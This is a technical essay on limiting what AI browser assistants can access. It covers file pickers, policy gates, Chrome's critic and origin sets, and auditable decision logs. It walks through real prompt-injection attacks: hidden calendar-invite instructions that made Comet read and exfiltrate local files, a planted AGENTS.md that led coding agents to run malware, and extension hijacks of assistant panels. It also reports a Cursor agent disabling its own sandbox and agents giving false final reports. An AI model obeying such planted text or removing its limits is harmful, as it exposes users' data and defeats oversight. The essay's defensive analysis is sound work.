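The assistant can attach the document without reading it. When it reaches the clinic's upload box, it can request a file from the browser. The browser opens the picker, with the clinic's address at the top, and the patient selects the document. The browser then places the file in the upload box. The model receives only a notice that a file is attached, so its provider never receives the contents.

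Other requests do require the model to read the file, so the browser should treat reading a file and passing it on as separate capabilities:

| Request | What the model receives | Where the information can go |
|---|---|---|
| "Attach my insurance document" | Confirmation that a file is attached | The clinic's upload box |
| "Copy the policy number from my insurance document" | The document's text | The model's provider, then one box on the form after the patient approves the number |
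| "What does my insurance cover?" | The document's text | The model's provider, then the patient |

In each case the patient selects one file, and the permission ends with the task. The clinic's page may upload the file as soon as the browser attaches it, so the patient should see where it will go before selecting it.

### Limits on sending after the assistant reads a file

A file picker controls which file the assistant gets, but not what the assistant does with it. Roesner and colleagues acknowledge that their own design has the same gap, since an application that has the user's data can leak it over the network. They left that problem to other techniques, such as information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go.

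The gap is wider for an assistant than for an ordinary app. An attacker needs control of an app's code to steal data through it, but prompt injection may be enough to steal data through an assistant. The planted text can be in the file itself, for instance if a fraudster emailed the patient the insurance document.

Once the model has read a private file, the browser should therefore block searches, messages and new web addresses, and allow only the destination the patient approved. The block has to last as long as the file's text remains in the interaction history, even if the user closes the file.

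Trail of Bits' rule, which treats each file as a separate origin, would be too strict for the second request in the table. The clinic's page and the document would count as two origins, so the assistant couldn't send anything, even to the clinic. The browser can make a narrow exception by showing the patient the policy number and, once the patient approves it, typing the number itself so that the model can't add anything else.

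That exception should cover one form field, not the clinic's whole site. If the site also publishes patient reviews, an attacker could plant a review instructing the assistant to post the policy number as a reply. The number would never leave the clinic's origin, but anyone could read it.

### How a calendar invitation exposed files in Comet

Zenity Labs used a calendar invitation to steal local files through Comet, which is also how its attack on 1Password began. The invitation described an ordinary job interview, but it also contained instructions for the assistant below a long stretch of blank lines, where few people would scroll.

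When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, those instructions sent it to a website the researchers controlled. The site presented the remaining steps as part of accepting the invitation. Comet opened a `file://` address, looked through the user's folders, and read a file of dummy passwords that the researchers had placed there. It then sent the file's contents to the researchers' server by opening a web address that included them.

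The user did nothing after the original request. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning only after it had sent the data. In another, which ran in the background while the calendar stayed on screen, Comet gave no warning.

The attack relied on Comet's existing ability to open web pages and, when a user asked, local folders, so it did not need a conventional software bug. The planted text made both operations look like steps in the user's task, which the researchers call "intent collision". They do not report a success rate, but they note that an attacker can practise on their own accounts until the wording works reliably, and then needs only one attempt on the real target.

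The repair took almost four months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity Labs reports the attack |
| 21 November 2025 | Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for companies, raises it to the top severity level |
| 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the report and says it is working on a fix |
| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity issues a fix |
| 27 January 2026 | Zenity Labs finds that the agent can still browse folders if the address is in a slightly different form |
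| 11 February 2026 | Perplexity issues a second fix |
| 13 February 2026 | Zenity Labs confirms that it works |

Perplexity's fix is a deterministic check in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever it has read. The user can still open them. Zenity Labs considers Comet's stricter confirmation requests a useful but softer protection.

The failed first fix shows a weakness of rules that check how an address begins. An attacker who finds a gap in such a rule can exploit it every time. Checking each attempt to read a file would be more reliable, because the check would apply however the address was written.

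A file picker would also have helped. The user had asked Comet to accept a meeting, so a prompt to choose a file would have been an obvious sign that something was wrong, and they could have closed it without losing anything.

### How an extension could take over Chrome's Gemini panel

The second failure came from a flaw in the panel that displays Gemini in Chrome, not from the model's judgement. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-0628 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

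The panel loads the same Gemini web application that a user can open in an ordinary tab, where it has no more access than any other website. In the panel, Chrome gave the application additional capabilities so that it could carry out complex tasks, including reading local files, taking screenshots, and using the camera and microphone.

Chrome lets extensions change web traffic, which is how ad blockers work. An extension with this common permission may alter the Gemini application in a tab, which does little harm. But Chrome failed to block the same change in the panel, so a malicious extension could insert code that had the same access as the panel. The user only had to have the extension installed and click the Gemini button.

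Unit 42 says that it reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, one day after Perplexity received the Comet report, and that Google released a fix in early January 2026. SecurityWeek gives the fixed version as 143.0.7499.192, with a .193 variant for Windows and macOS. Public accounts came later, including Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) in March. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing browser and promotes it in Unit 42's article, but Google reproduced the problem, so the flaw itself is not in doubt.

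Google fixed the flaw that let an extension take over the panel. The flaw could do so much damage because the panel always had access to local files, even when the user wanted only a summary. If the panel had received files only through a picker, an extension that took it over could have read files the user had already given it, but not the rest of the disk. The extension could still have shown a convincing fake message, because people trust a panel that belongs to the browser.

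The problem extended beyond Chrome. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) covered BragJack, a demonstration that one malicious extension could control AI features in five Chromium-based products and, in some cases, reach local files. The extension redirected traffic to give each assistant a complete set of instructions, according to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. The Chrome flaw was again CVE-2026-0628, and the Edge flaw was CVE-2026-55945. Google and Microsoft have issued patches.

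### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

Web pages can also put files on a computer for an agent to read later. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a case in which the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder.

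Developers put AGENTS.md files in their projects to tell coding agents how to work there, and Codex reads and follows the one in its folder when it starts. This is reasonable in a folder whose contents the developer has checked. But a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, under a name set by the page. Operating systems prompt the user before running a downloaded program, but not before opening a text file, even though an agent may follow the instructions in it.

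The researchers ran the real file with Codex on an isolated machine, and the agent fetched and ran the malicious code. They also reproduced the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tests show that a website could have planted the file on the customer's computer, but nobody knew how it had actually got there.

Forever Security's estimate of how many people are exposed is less clear. In one part of its account, the company says about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. In another, it says half of companies have employees who run such assistants at all, which is a much weaker claim. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out, in discussing the company's research, that it also sells monitoring for AI agents.

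Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. That seems too pessimistic, since an agent could refuse to take instructions from the Downloads folder or ask the user before following a file that came from the web. For a browser assistant, the simplest protection is to treat every local file as evidence and never as instructions, even when the user selected it.

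### Browsers built into coding tools

A week later, the same company published flaws in the browsers inside five coding tools, under the name EMBRACE. Developers use these browsers to preview the web pages they are building. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read other local files, and only the browser writes the address bar. The makers of each tool had loosened its browser's restrictions to make previews work, and in each tool one of these rules failed.

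| Tool | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|
| Cursor | Ran an attacker's command on the computer |
| GitHub Copilot | Displayed a false address |
| Codex, VS Code, Claude Desktop | Used one local file to read the rest of the disk |

In the file attacks, the developer opened what looked like a page from a financial report. Claude Desktop and VS Code were supposed to confine such a page to its project folder, but their checks missed the background scripts the page could start. Codex had no folder check. On the researchers' own machine, the page collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. As of 29 October, Codex and VS Code had no fix.

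Limiting an assistant to one file offers little protection if that file can run code that opens others. The browser should extract the document's text without running its scripts, and should apply the one-file limit to anything the document starts.

The companies disagree with the researchers about who is responsible. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because their tools ask developers whether they trust a project folder before opening it. According to Zorz, however, Anthropic accepted a report from another company, Noma Security, one day after the one it declined. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, says everyone says yes because the tool is unusable otherwise, and that the question "provides zero protection to the user". He overstates this, since a wary developer can decline. But the question covers a whole folder and appears before the developer knows what the project will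 do, which is what the 2012 paper criticised in permission lists.

In the Cursor attack, the sandbox blocked a command that the developer had approved with one keypress. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. An assistant should not be able to remove a limit on its file access, because it may do so just to finish a task.

### A total ban or one file at a time?

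A total ban on opening local files is easier to build and explain. It would have stopped the Comet attack at the first `file://` address, and it leaves no decision for a tired user to get wrong. The inconvenience is also smaller than it may seem, because the clinic patient can let the assistant complete the rest of the form and then attach the document by hand in a few seconds.

A ban on opening local files is a bigger burden for someone who submits twenty receipts a month or wants help understanding a long policy. They may look for a way around it, such as pasting the whole document into the chat, where nothing restricts what happens to it afterwards, or using a desktop agent that can read entire folders. Either would be worse than a file picker that gives the assistant access to only one file.

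Access to one file at a time also has problems. The patient might select the wrong document, or one that contains a relative's details as well as their own. Tasks can't run while the user is away, because someone has to choose each file. The method also depends on the browser enforcing the limit on every route to local files, which Chrome's panel and the coding tools did not do.

The two approaches can work together, because a browser can ban the assistant from finding files and still let the user hand one over. Perplexity's fix already does part of this by blocking the agent from `file://` addresses while leaving them open to the user. A browser could go further and give its panel no standing access to files, block folder selection, and accept a file only from a picker that the user operates. It could refuse some files even then, such as login keys and the browser's own password store, because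 almost no web task needs them.

Coding tools need a different arrangement, because an agent cannot repair a program by asking for each of its 300 files. A separate environment that contains only the project suits them better. Most requests in a general-purpose browser involve no local file, so it is reasonable to ask the patient to choose the file when one is needed.

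## How does a request get more access than the default allows?

When the clinic patient selects a file, that choice also gives permission. Most other kinds of access have no built-in step where the user gives permission. Under the page-only default, the assistant can read the registration page but cannot type in the form, open another site or press "Submit". Each of these requires a grant, which is a limited permission for a stated operation. A policy gate, a check outside the assistant's main model, issues or refuses the grant. Moving from the default to wider access this way is called escalation.

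To submit the registration form, the assistant and the browser would go through six steps:

1. The assistant proposes an operation. Its model returns text such as "press Submit on the registration form", which has no effect by itself.
2. The policy gate works out which capabilities the operation needs and whether an existing grant already covers them.
3. If no grant covers them, the gate allows the operation, refuses it or asks the patient.
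4. If the answer is yes, the gate issues a grant.
5. The browser enforces the grant by comparing what the assistant tries to do with what the grant permits, and it blocks anything else.
6. The grant ends when the assistant has used it, when its time runs out or when the patient revokes it.

The decision in step 3 may need judgement, but the comparison in step 5 does not. If a model-based gate makes a mistake, the result is one unwise grant with fixed limits, and the assistant still cannot access the patient's other accounts.

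After a refusal, the assistant may look for another way to finish the task. This is often harmless, as when it finds the clinic's opening hours on a different page. Several refusals in a row suggest that something is wrong, so the browser should then stop and ask the patient. If the patient has left the computer and nobody answers the gate's prompt, the browser should treat the request as refused.

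### What a grant contains

A grant needs six fields to be specific enough for the browser to enforce and for the patient to understand.

| Field | What it settles | Grant for submitting the clinic form |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | What the assistant may do | Press "Submit" |
| Object | What it may do it to | The registration form in this tab, with the answers the patient approved |
| Destination | Where the data may go | The clinic's origin |
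| Purpose | Which request it serves | "Register me as a new patient" |
| Duration | When it expires | Two minutes after approval, or sooner if the tab leaves the page |
| Number of uses | How often the assistant may use it | Once |

Leaving out any field widens the grant. Without the object, the assistant could submit a different form on the same site, such as one that cancels an appointment. Without the destination, it could submit a form whose code sends the answers to another company. Without a limit on uses, an assistant that missed the confirmation page might submit the form again and register the patient twice.

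The browser can enforce five of the fields with fixed rules. It allows an operation only if:

operation matches AND object matches AND destination matches AND time remains AND uses remain

This condition doesn't include purpose because a fixed rule can't determine whether pressing a button helps to register a patient. A model-based check can assess the purpose before the gate issues the grant, but the browser shouldn't rely on that check afterwards.

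Narrow grants can require the user to approve more requests. If the clinic's form has ten pages, approving every "Next" button separately would be tiresome, so one grant could cover nine uses of "Next" on the clinic's origin and another could cover the final "Submit". The destination field applies only to submission, so it doesn't stop a page's scripts from copying answers as the assistant types.

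### Chrome's layered design

Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Parker had described the checks around it about seven weeks earlier. Google assumes that a hostile page may manipulate the main model, called the planner, because the planner has to read pages to choose its next step. Google trains the planner to resist known attacks and also puts several checks between it and the browser.

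The User Alignment Critic is a separate model, also built with Gemini. After the planner proposes an action, the critic checks whether it serves the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content. If a comment on the clinic's site led the planner to propose opening the patient's email, the critic would receive the patient's goal and a description of a step unrelated to registering, but not the comment.

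With this limited view, the critic may also miss that a button labelled "Continue" actually cancels an appointment, if the metadata doesn't show it. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that it also has a simpler job. When the critic vetoes an action, it gives the planner feedback so that the planner can try a different plan. If this keeps failing, the planner can return control to the user.

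The second layer limits which sites the assistant can use. For each session, the design keeps two sets of origins:

- Read-only origins, whose content the assistant can read.
- Read-writable origins, where it can also click and type.

If a frame's origin is in neither the read-only set nor the read-writable set, the browser doesn't send the frame's content to the model. Suppose the patient needs a policy number from an insurer's website. If the insurer's site is read-only and the clinic's is read-writable, the assistant could copy the number from the insurer's site to the clinic's, but it could not write the patient's medical answers into the insurer's site.

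Keeping the read-only and read-writable sets separate reduces the number of routes for a leak. With four read-only origins and one read-writable origin, data can cross between origins by only four routes, each ending at the writable origin. If all five were writable, each could receive data from the other four, giving twenty routes. In general, r read-only and w read-writable origins allow w(r + w − 1) routes.

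The planner proposes origins for the sets, and a gating function approves those that are relevant to the task. Like the critic, the gating function does not receive untrusted web content. The planner can use pages that the user explicitly shared during the session, but still needs the function's approval to add a new origin. Chrome also divides other tools into read and write tools, and checks whether each call suits the task.

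When the planner tries to open a site outside the readable set, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant before Chrome loads it. The same check applies when a page tries to send the tab to a new origin. An address can carry private data even if the site is relevant, so Chrome also requires that addresses written by the model be known and public. An advertiser's address with the patient's date of birth added to the end would normally fail, because nobody would have published it before.

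Some steps need the user's agreement even if they fit the task. Chrome asks the user before the assistant visits any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information, and before the password manager signs in. It also tries to pause before the assistant makes payments, sends messages or takes other consequential actions. A classifier scans every page the assistant reads for prompt injection and can block actions based on content it flags.

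| Chrome's check | What it decides | Type |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | Whether an action serves the user's goal | Model-based |
| Gating function | Whether a new origin is relevant | Model-based |
| Enforcement of the origin sets | Whether an origin is in the required set | Deterministic |
| Check on model-written addresses | Whether the address is known and public | Deterministic |
| List of sensitive sites | Whether to ask before opening a site | Deterministic |
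| Confirmation of consequential actions | Whether to ask before a payment, message or similar step | Both |
| Prompt-injection classifier | Whether a page is trying to misdirect the model | Model-based |

The deterministic checks test for narrower conditions than the model-based ones. The list of sensitive sites can miss a small clinic, for example. The origin sets are also only as reliable as the gating function's choices. If the function wrongly accepts a hostile site, the browser will enforce a set that includes that site.

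Parker gives no error rates for the critic or the gating function. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of these boundaries.

### What Chrome has released

The first release was simpler than the full design and, according to Parker, tracked only the read-writable set. Chrome could thus limit where the assistant acted but had no separate set of sites that the assistant could only read. This fits the tests of seven products in early 2026, in which Gemini read frames from other origins.

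The code that controls navigation in Chromium (2025) gives a more detailed picture. When the assistant tries to open a page, the code makes its decision in this order:

1. It checks the employer's policy, if there is one. A site that the policy explicitly allows opens at once, and a site that it explicitly blocks does not open.
2. It checks a fixed list of allowed and blocked moves, based on both the current page and the destination.
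3. If neither settles the matter and the destination has the same origin as the current page, the page opens.
4. For a different origin, the code checks whether the user has already approved it during this task. If not, it checks whether the site is sensitive.
5. If the site is sensitive, the browser asks the user. If it has no way to ask, it blocks the page.
6. If the site is not sensitive and the task already has access to its origin, the page opens.
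7. If the origin is new and not sensitive, the result depends on a setting. The browser can open the page, ask the user or ask Google's server.

Steps 4 and 5 closely match the escalation sequence. When the user approves a request, the browser remembers the approval as a grant for one origin that lasts no longer than the task. But the grant doesn't limit how often the assistant can return to that origin or what it can do there.

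Earlier steps can also bypass later ones. An employer's explicit permission skips the question about sensitive sites. Because step 3 works by origin, this code does not prompt again when the assistant moves from a clinic's opening hours to medical records on the same origin.

A check on relevance would matter most at step 7. However, Chromium's published default settings left confirmation of new origins off, so the browser would open a new site unless it was sensitive or blocked. Another setting, on by default, let a request to use a tool add a new origin implicitly. Blocklist enforcement and prompts about sensitive sites were both on by default.

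These defaults come from one version of the code, and Google can change such settings for groups of users. Google's servers may also check relevance before an action reaches the browser, so Chrome could have a relevance check even though this part of the browser did not require one by default. Comments in Chromium's code also describe a "dark launch" mode, in which the browser asks the server about a new origin but only logs the answer. Developers can use this mode, which was also off by default, to count how many useful tasks a stricter gate would interrupt before they turn the gate on.

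The same settings file covers two of the routes to local files. By default, Chrome blocked the assistant from using the File System Access API's picker and left the user to handle the picker for saving downloads.

By August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) was describing the critic as part of auto browse. Berschadski, who manages Chrome's products for businesses, also wrote that Google was limiting the assistant to origins relevant to the task, but did not mention a separate read-only set. For companies, Google applies an employee's access limits to the assistant, so an employee who cannot export certain data cannot use the assistant to export it.

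Users now also approve a plan. According to Google's help page, they describe the task, review Gemini's plan and click "Start Task". Another copy of the page from Google lacks this step, so Google probably added it after launch. The approval is broad, because Gemini still chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them.

The help page separates steps that the user confirms from steps that the user may have to complete personally. At the clinic, this could work as follows:

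| Step at the clinic | What Chrome aims to do |
|---|---|
| Start the registration | Ask for confirmation |
| Open a site with highly sensitive health data | Ask for confirmation |
| Create a patient account | Hand over to the patient |
| Accept the clinic's terms | Hand over to the patient |
| Submit the form | Ask for confirmation |
| Pay a deposit | Hand over to the patient |

Handing a step over to the user is safer than asking for confirmation, because the assistant never performs it. At launch, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the button themselves to buy something or post on social media. But Google describes most of these protections as aims, and its help page warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission.

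The patient can withdraw access by clicking "Stop", closing the task's tab or taking over. A separate setting turns off auto browse altogether.

### How Edge and Claude in Chrome ask

Edge's relevance checks address the same problem as Chrome's critic but involve the user sooner. In its 2025 preview, Microsoft used a second model to detect when a task seemed to have drifted from the original request. Edge then paused and named the site. In Microsoft's example, the assistant had gone to Wikipedia, and Edge displayed a message that the site "might not be related to this action" and asked the user whether to continue.

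When Chrome's critic raises a false alarm, the planner has to try again. When Edge raises one, it asks the user, who may have information the model lacks. For example, if the clinic uses an outside booking company, the patient may be expecting that company's site to open. But the patient might equally not recognise the company's name and have no better basis for deciding than the model had.

Chrome identifies sensitive sites from a fixed list, whereas Microsoft says that Edge stops and asks the user when its model detects a sensitive context, such as email, banking or health. A model can recognise a small clinic that isn't on any list, but it can also make mistakes or be misled by a page disguised as something else.

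Edge combines these judgements with the site approvals that its three levels control, and with a firmer block on known scams. If Microsoft's SmartScreen service identifies a site as dangerous, the browser prevents the assistant from clicking past the warning page. When the preview began, Microsoft was also testing a tool called Task Tracker, which looks for changes inside the model after it reads outside content. A large change may mean the content has altered the model's goal. The tool could detect an attack before the assistant proposes a suspicious operation, but Microsoft was still trying to reduce false alarms.

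Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension (called Claude for Chrome in earlier tests), can ask for approval at the start of a task. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes a restrictive mode in which Claude proposes a plan, lists the domains it expects to visit and waits for approval. Chrome's plan, as Google describes it, does not tell the user where the assistant intends to go.

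In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of a discussion, one participant proposed a stricter version. The user would let the assistant read and act on Gmail, for example, for a single task or part of one, and the assistant would be signed out of everything else. This improves security because the user decides before the assistant has read any hostile pages for the task.

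A plan made at the start can't anticipate everything, though. If the clinic's form turns out to need a number from the insurer's site, the assistant should have to ask for an addition to the plan. Borah reports that in one test, Claude went to a domain that was not in the approved plan, with no attacker involved. Borah works for a company that sells security for AI agents and does not say how often this happened, but even one case shows that the approved list was not a fixed limit in that test. If the browser had turned the list into a grant, it would have blocked the new domain until the user approved it.

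### A proposal for agents that control browsers from outside

The checks in Chrome and Edge protect those browsers' own assistants. Other companies' agents can control a browser from outside through WebDriver BiDi, a protocol designed for automated software testing. A test program normally belongs to the person who runs the browser, so the protocol assumes complete trust between the two and gives the program almost unlimited control.

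In November 2026, Chromium engineers at Google proposed a "restricted session" for AI agents, according to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026). An agent would start with only default permissions and have to request any others. Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) lists navigating, clicking and running scripts among the actions that would need authorisation.

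The browser would enforce an access control list, a table of what the agent may do. Europa Press describes three main parts:

- The origins that the agent may visit.
- The commands that it may send to the browser.
- The events that it may receive, which are the browser's notices about what is happening, such as a page finishing loading.

The permissions could apply everywhere or only in certain tabs. The list would also specify which links and other navigation elements the agent could activate, for instance by clicking. Restricting events matters as well as restricting commands, because an agent can learn about the user's browsing from event notices without clicking anything.

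Compared with the six fields of a grant, the proposal covers some much better than others:

| Field of a grant | Closest part of the proposal |
|---|---|
| Operation | Permitted commands |
| Object | Permitted tabs and elements |
| Destination | Permitted origins |
| Purpose | None reported |
| Duration | The session, unless the user revokes access sooner |
| Number of uses | None reported |

In an example from 凤凰网's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁* (2026), the user allows an agent to look for products on a shopping site but not to open an outside payment site. The permission to click is less precise because it also covers delete buttons. An agent allowed to click on the clinic's site might press "Cancel appointment" as easily as "Next".

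Europa Press says the browser could mark the tabs that an agent is controlling and let the user revoke permissions, pause the session or stop the agent. The off switch would then be in the browser, outside the agent's control, and would work on any company's agent that used the restricted session. An agent that could open an ordinary, unrestricted session would avoid the limits completely, so the browser or the user would have to block that.

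The proposal is a prototype, and Google has not decided whether to ship it in Chrome, according to 凤凰网. The engineers hope other browsers will adopt it too. The prototype is evidence that browser developers consider this kind of gate feasible, but it doesn't show that such a gate is protecting users.

### Can an attacker fool the gate?

Adding a gate also gives attackers something new to deceive or bypass. Researchers have already subverted approval steps and assistant panels, according to Borah and to Ofonagoro (2026) in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*. A gate therefore helps only if it is harder for attackers to control than the assistant it checks.

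The first requirement is to keep hostile text away from the gate, as Chrome does with its critic. Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly". An indirect route may remain, because the planner reads the page and then proposes the action that the critic assesses. If the metadata included the planner's explanation, an attacker could try to influence it. The browser already has the current origin, the type of element and the address to which a form will send its answers, so it should supply these facts to the gate instead of leaving that to the planner.

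The approval also has to come from a person. A participant in the W3C discussion pointed out that an agent can click "yes" when a website asks for confirmation. Borah says that an approval gate that a program can satisfy is "a logging feature, not a control". The approval prompt should appear in a part of the browser that web pages, extensions and the assistant cannot operate, and it should accept only physical input, like a protected file picker. If the prompt appeared inside the assistant's panel, anyone who took over the panel could answer it.

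Next, the browser has to do exactly what the patient approved. A script might add an answer to the form after the patient approves it, so the browser has to compare the form with the approved list just before submission. Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU, and Chromium's agent code includes a test with that abbreviation in its name.

The gate must also refuse a request when it cannot finish a check. Chromium does this for sensitive sites when it has no way to ask the user. The assistant must not be able to change the gate's settings.

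Even a gate that meets all these requirements can make mistakes if it relies on a model. The risk that an attack gets past both the planner and the critic is:

P(planner deceived) × P(critic approves, given that the planner was deceived)

Suppose attacks deceive the planner 10% of the time, and the critic, tested separately, wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions. If these errors were independent, 1% of attacks would succeed. But attacks that deceive the planner may also tend to produce actions that look reasonable. If the critic approved half of those actions, 5% of attacks would succeed. A developer therefore can't test the two models separately and multiply the results, and has to test the critic on actions that a deceived planner actually proposes.

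This is a good reason to put deterministic limits around the model-based ones. One participant in the W3C discussion described a fixed "outer envelope" that would control which sites an agent can act on and where it can paste data or use autofill. An "inner envelope" would govern the actions the outer one allows, and model-based defences might be enough for many of them. If the critic made a mistake, the attacker would still be confined to the permitted sites and operations.

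Another participant objected that a lot can go wrong within any set of limits. If the user sets a maximum price, a shop can still persuade the agent to choose a product that costs slightly more than it should. People respond to sales tactics in different ways, but copies of the same agent tend to respond alike, so a trick that works on one customer's agent may work on thousands. The first participant agreed but considered this a separate problem, and less frightening than a shop, or someone commenting on its site, being able to read the user's email.

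That reply is a persuasive defence of gates, but it also shows their limit. At the clinic, a gate can ensure that the assistant submits one form, once, to the right origin, with the answers the patient approved. But if the assistant has chosen an appointment on the wrong day and the patient approves it without noticing, the submission will still match the grant in every field.

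## How can these decisions be audited?

Suppose the patient arrives at the clinic on Thursday and learns that the appointment was on Tuesday. The assistant may have picked the wrong day and the patient may have approved it without noticing, or a script may have changed the form after the patient approved it. The patient can't tell which from memory. Anyone who investigates needs to answer five questions:

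- Which rule applied?
- What did the policy gate know when it decided?
- Who approved the operation, and what did the prompt show them?
- What did the browser then do?
- Did that match the approval?

### Action logs and decision logs

An action log lists what happened, such as "09:14:21, pressed Submit", which is enough to answer only the fourth question. A decision log records each request to the gate, the facts available to it, the rule it applied and the result. If the gate stops the assistant from opening the patient's email, the refusal appears in the decision log, but the action log may have no entry. However, a decision log can't show whether the browser followed the gate's decision. An investigator needs both logs, linked by a shared reference number.

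An action log can look normal even after an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. In a browser, the entry "assistant opened email" would look just as ordinary unless the log also showed that the user had asked only for a summary.

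Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a working format for recording decisions made by Open Policy Agent, which is software that other programs query before they allow an action. One sample entry records a query about whether a program may release the page "/salary/bob", along with the answer, the time, a unique decision number and the revision of the policy that produced the answer.

### Rules written as code

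An investigator has to guess how the gate applied an instruction such as "be careful with forms", but a rule written as code always gives the same result for the same facts. Cedar is a language for writing such rules. A program sends a request to Cedar's engine, which returns "allow" or "deny", and the program acts on that result.

A Cedar policy for the three clinic requests could look like this:

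```
@id("read-page")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"readPage",
  resource
)
when { resource.isCurrentPage };

@id("fill-form")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action in [Action::"typeAnswers", Action::"submitForm"],
  resource
)
when { context.approved && context.destination == resource.origin };

@id("attach-file")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
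  action == Action::"attachFile",
  resource
)
when { context.approved && context.destination == resource.origin };

@id("no-folder-search")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"searchFolders", resource);
```

Each rule states who may do what, and to which object. The first lets the assistant read the current page. The second lets it type answers and submit them if the patient has approved that step and the data goes to the form's own origin. The browser sets `approved` to true only if the form still contains the answers on the patient's approved list. Under the third rule, the patient approves by selecting the document in the file picker. The last rule stops any program from searching folders.

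The engine denies anything that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, according to Cedar. No rule mentions other tabs, so the assistant can't read the patient's bank tab. The ban on folder searches is redundant for now, but it would still hold if someone later added an overly broad `permit` rule. The ban has no conditions because a rule doesn't match when a fact it needs is missing. That is safe for a `permit` rule, which then grants no access, but a `forbid` rule would fail to block anything.

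Cedar has no "ask" answer, so the gate has to work out when to ask. It can run the policy twice, first with `approved` set to false and then with it set to true:

| Operation | Without approval | With approval | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current page | Allow | Allow | Goes ahead |
| Submit the form to the clinic | Deny | Allow | Asks the patient |
| Submit the form to an advertiser | Deny | Deny | Refuses |

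The patient never gets a prompt for something the policy would deny. Open Policy Agent's language, Rego, can return values other than true and false, so a Rego policy could return "ask" directly.

### Versions, tests and replay

To replay a decision, an investigator loads the policy version named in the log, runs it on the recorded facts and compares the result with the logged decision. If they differ, either the log entry is wrong or incomplete, or the gate used different rules from the ones it recorded. Replay can't show whether the recorded facts were true. If the browser recorded an approval when the patient had actually closed the prompt, replay would produce the same mistaken "allow".

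Replay also fails if a rule depends on something the log omits, such as the time or a reply from a website. One of Cedar's sample rules avoids this by treating the current time as one of the recorded facts. Open Policy Agent can log the results of functions whose output varies, including web requests. But if a log entry is too large to upload, it drops those results and keeps the rest, so decisions that relied on long outside replies may be impossible to replay.

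Each change to the rules needs a new version number and a set of tests. For the clinic policy, the tests would include checking that it allows reading the current page and denies reading another tab or submitting an approved form to another company. The developer can also run last month's recorded requests through the new version. If 12 decisions out of 10,000 change, a person can review all 12 before the release.

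A new version of the rules doesn't protect users if the gate keeps relying on earlier decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit a permission that is no longer valid. If the gate checks every operation when the assistant attempts it, rule changes take effect immediately and each attempt has its own log entry.

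### Recording a model's judgement

Model-based checks, such as Chrome's critic, are harder to replay. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and its provider may replace or withdraw it before anyone investigates. The log therefore has to preserve what the model answered at the time. A useful record contains:

- the model's exact version and settings
- the instructions and metadata it received
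- its unedited answer, including any score
- the threshold that turned the score into a decision

The investigator can then treat the critic's answer as another recorded fact. If the critic gave an action a risk score of 0.7 and the policy requires asking the user above 0.5, replay can confirm that the gate should have asked, but not that 0.7 was a sensible score. If the same model is still available, the investigator can run it on the stored input 20 times. If it approves the action in 11 runs and rejects it in nine, it could almost as easily have rejected the action originally.

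A model's explanation of its decision is weaker evidence than a record of its operations, because the explanation can be false. Some agents' final messages were false in the *AgentTell* tests. The log can include explanations, but the browser should label them as the model's account and record the operations itself.

### A log entry for the clinic form

This is a complete entry for submitting the registration form, with invented values:

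| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number | D-4471 | Connects the decision to the action |
| Request | "Register me as a new patient" | What did the gate know? |
| Operation and object | Submit form F-9e27, which has nine answers | What did the gate know? |
| Page and destination | Both https://clinic.example | What did the gate know? |
| Critic | Version 12, risk score 0.1, threshold 0.5, input stored under C-880 | What did the gate know? |
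| Policy and rule | Version 7, "fill-form" | Which rule applied? |
| First answer | Deny without approval, allow with it, so ask | Which rule applied? |
| Approval | The patient, by mouse, in the browser's own prompt at 09:14:19 on 2 December 2026 | Who approved? |
| Prompt | Template 3, with the clinic's address and all nine answers | What did the prompt show them? |
| Grant | One use, until 09:16:19 | What did the patient's approval permit? |
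| Fingerprint of the approved answers | 8c1f… | Did the action match? |
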